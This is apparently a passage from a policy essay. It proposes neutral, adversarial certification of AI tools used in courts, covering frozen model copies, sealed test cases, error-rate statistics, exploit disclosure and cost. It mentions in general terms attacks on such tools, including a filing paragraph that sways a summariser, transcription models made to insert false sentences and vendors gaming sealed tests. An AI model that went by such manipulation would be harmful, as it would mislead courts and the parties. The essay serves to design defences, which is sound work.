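The design that follows is a synthesis. No court uses it as a whole, but it draws on these protocols and on the record of DNA software, transcription, red-teaming and smart cards. It assumes a neutral body, which could be a court-appointed expert in one case or a standing institute for a tool that many courts use. The test has six steps:

1. The neutral states what the tool is for, who the attacker is, and how much time, money and access the attacker has.
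2. The vendor deposits a frozen copy, including the model version, settings and prompts. Experts for both sides may run it under a protective order.
3. Each side names ten families of cases that it cares about, and both agree on what counts as an error, before anyone sees a result.
4. The neutral collects cases with known answers for each family, keeps them sealed and runs the tool on them.
5. Experts for each side attack the frozen copy within the stated budget.
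6. The neutral publishes the families that the tool passed, the errors in each, which side each error would have helped, and the attacks that worked.

| Element | What a motivated party could do without it | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated use and attack budget | Rely on a pass from small cases in a large one | Smart-card certificates |
| Frozen copy open to both sides | Hide a weakness behind trade secrecy | Defence inspection of STRmix's code under protective orders in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* |
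| Sealed cases held by a neutral | Train the tool on the test | NIST's tests of face-matching programs |
| Families named in advance | Report a good average, or pick a bad subgroup afterwards | None in full; the defence's choice of cases is still a proposal |
| Errors reported by the side they favour | Pass with errors that all help one side | DNA studies that count false matches and missed matches separately |
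| Every run logged | Show the court only the best run | The Cerebras protocol |
| Original kept | Leave a useful error that nobody can check | Irish court recordings |
| Agreed fallback | Argue that it is too late to do without the tool | The repeated search in the Broiler Chicken protocol |
| Expiry | Rely on a certificate for a different or broken version | Smart-card certificates tied to one version |

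In a single lawsuit, the two sides are the parties. When a court buys a summarising tool, there are no parties yet, so others have to stand in for them. Public defenders and prosecutors could choose the families for a criminal court, and tenants' advisers and landlords' associations could choose them for a housing court. The tenants' advisers might name handwritten forms, angry letters and filings by people writing in a second language, and the landlords' associations might name long leases with many amendments. A party in a later case could still ask for a new family, but the family's features would have to come from the case file.

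Reporting errors by the side they favour would reveal a slant that the overall error rate does not show. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 2,000 tests. If 10 favour tenants and 10 favour landlords, the landlords have little reason to prefer it. If 18 favour landlords, the error rate is the same, but an even-handed tool that made 20 errors would split them at least that unevenly, in either direction, only about once in 2,500 times.

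The budget for attacking a tool during the test should limit which disputes its certificate covers. If experts with $10,000 to spend found no way to mislead the tool, a court has some reason to use it in a $5,000 dispute but little reason to use it in a $1 million one.

The fallback has to be ready before the tool fails. A court can return to the audio if a transcript fails, and a judge can read the filings if a summary does. A document search can continue with human reviewers, but only if the timetable allows it, as the FTC learned when it asked for higher recall 11 days before the deadline. A failure in one family should suspend the tool for that family and for pending cases that depend on it, while other uses continue.

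Expiry is awkward because vendors update AI tools often. Twigger notices updates almost every day in some of the tools she uses and wonders whether the Cerebras parties must document each one. A frozen copy avoids this problem only if the vendor keeps it running, which the contract has to require because AI companies routinely withdraw old models.

### How many test cases would it take?

Suppose both sides consider an error rate of 1% or more unacceptable. By the rule of three, 300 tests without an error are enough to rule out such a rate in one family with 95% confidence. But if each side contributes ten families, a tool with a 1% error rate in all twenty has about a 64% chance of passing at least one by luck.

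To keep the overall risk at 5%, each family can have a risk of only 5% ÷ 20 = 0.25%. A tool with an error rate of 1% gets through n tests without an error with probability 0.99^n, so the test needs:

0.99^n ≤ 0.0025, which gives n ≥ ln(0.0025) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 597

Each family needs 597 tests, or 11,940 for all twenty, because the certificate lists the families that the tool passed. If one failure meant refusing the tool altogether, 300 tests per family would be enough.

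Good tools often fail under a rule that allows no errors. A tool that errs once in a thousand cases has a 55% chance of passing any one family, so it would probably fail about nine of the twenty. The neutral could instead run about 1,500 tests per family and allow five errors. The risk of passing a bad family would stay the same, but the good tool would pass each family more than 99% of the time. This would take about 30,000 tests across the twenty families.

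Whether this is practical depends on the tool. If each test of a transcription system is a one-minute clip, 12,000 tests use 200 hours of audio, which would take people between 800 and 2,000 hours to transcribe if the recordings are clear. If a lawyer takes half an hour to check a summary against a filing, 12,000 summaries take 6,000 hours, or about three lawyers for a year. For DNA software, 12,000 tests are not feasible at present, because even the largest STRmix study had only 2,825 mixtures. Families can overlap, so one mixture could count as a two-person sample, a faint sample and a sample from a particular instrument. If every mixture belonged to three families, about 4,000 would be enough.

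These tests cannot replace the attacks in step 5, which need a simpler pass mark. The system passes if the experts do not find a way to cause a defined failure within the budget.

### Who has to report a known exploit?

When a test is open to both sides, each would want to keep what it learns secret. For example, a litigant who discovers that a certain paragraph sways a court's summarising tool gains most by telling nobody.

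Vendors are the easiest to regulate, because a certificate is worth money to them. A court could require them, as a condition of certification, to report any flaw they learn of, as the voting-machine bill that California's Secretary of State sponsored would have done. The neutral should immediately tell the courts that use the tool, even if it keeps the details confidential until the vendor has repaired the flaw. Estonia's authorities learned of the ROCA flaw about six months after the chipmaker did, which would be a long delay if courts were convicting people on a tool's output.

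American prosecutors must already give the defence evidence that favours the accused, including material that undermines a witness. A prosecutor who knew that a DNA program failed on samples like the defendant's would probably have to disclose that. Defendants have no matching duty, and a defence lawyer may save a program's weakness for cross-examination. But the lawyer's expert could report the flaw to the neutral once the case is over. Protective orders would have to allow this expressly, so that experts are not bound to silence, as one in the *Caneiro* murder case said he was.

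The Tesla protocol suggests a rule for civil cases that would be easy to extend. If a party may not withhold a document it knows to be relevant just because the software missed it, it should also not rely on any output it knows to be wrong. This would cover errors that have already happened, but would not require a party to reveal a method that could produce new ones.

Paying people to report exploits could reveal some of those methods. Suppose an exploit raises a party's chance of winning a $1 million claim by five percentage points. The exploit would be worth about $50,000 to a one-time litigant and about $10 million to an insurer with 200 such claims. A reward of $20,000 might persuade a student or a security researcher to report it, but would not tempt the insurer. The neutral would have to hope that someone else finds it. If ten teams each had an independent 30% chance, at least one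 would find it 97% of the time. The chance would be lower in practice because teams often try the same things, and about 80 evaluations missed the flaw in Infineon's chips.

### Would it be fair, and would it be safe?

Cost is the most serious difficulty. Guha and colleagues expect the imbalance between rich and poor parties to be small or manageable, because the most complex cases usually have well-funded lawyers on both sides and other parties can adapt an existing protocol. They maintain a public collection of protocols for this purpose. The collection helps a small law firm suing a large company, but it does much less for a tenant or a criminal defendant, because somebody still has to read the sample.

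A standing test would cost less per case than a new test each time. If 6,000 hours of checking cost $600,000 and the tool served 20,000 cases before its certification expired, the cost would be $30 a case, which the vendor could pay as a fee. The neutral, not the vendor, would then have to choose the checkers. Publicly funded defenders would also need a budget to choose families and run attacks, or they could not take part in practice.

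Producing parties have the opposite complaint, that testing makes software more expensive than the methods it replaces. Guha and colleagues cite Andrew Peck, a New York judge who warned that holding software to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review could discourage people from using it. The Broiler Chicken protocol avoided this double standard by testing human reviewers in the same way. A court could test interpreters, clerks and analysts too, and might find that a tool that failed was still better than the person it would replace. In that case both sides might sensibly agree to use the tool and put the families it failed on record.

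Sealed cases will leak in time. Even if nobody copies them, the vendor learns something from each result. If a vendor submits ten slightly different versions of a tool, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The neutral should therefore use fresh cases for each attempt, limit the number of attempts and publish all of them. Guha and colleagues would prefer public benchmarks made from real litigation documents, because companies that are often in court already have private ones. The neutral can combine the two approaches by publishing each set of cases after retiring it.

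Giving both sides a copy of the tool also gives attackers something to practise on. The attacks that made transcription models insert false sentences required a full copy of each model. For such tools, experts could instead send recordings to a machine controlled by the neutral, which would log every attempt and never release the model. This offers little protection if the tool is built on an open model that anyone can download or a commercial one that anyone can query. Then a well-funded party can practise whatever the court decides, and closing the official test would mainly stop its poorer opponent from testing the tool.

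An expert who has attacked the tool will also remember what worked. Patent courts worry similarly about lawyers who see a competitor's secret designs, and sometimes bar them temporarily from drafting patents in the same field. A court could likewise bar the testers from helping to write filings that the tool will read. This bar would be much narrower than the ban on research interests that TrueAllele's maker tried to impose, and would still let the most knowledgeable people take part.
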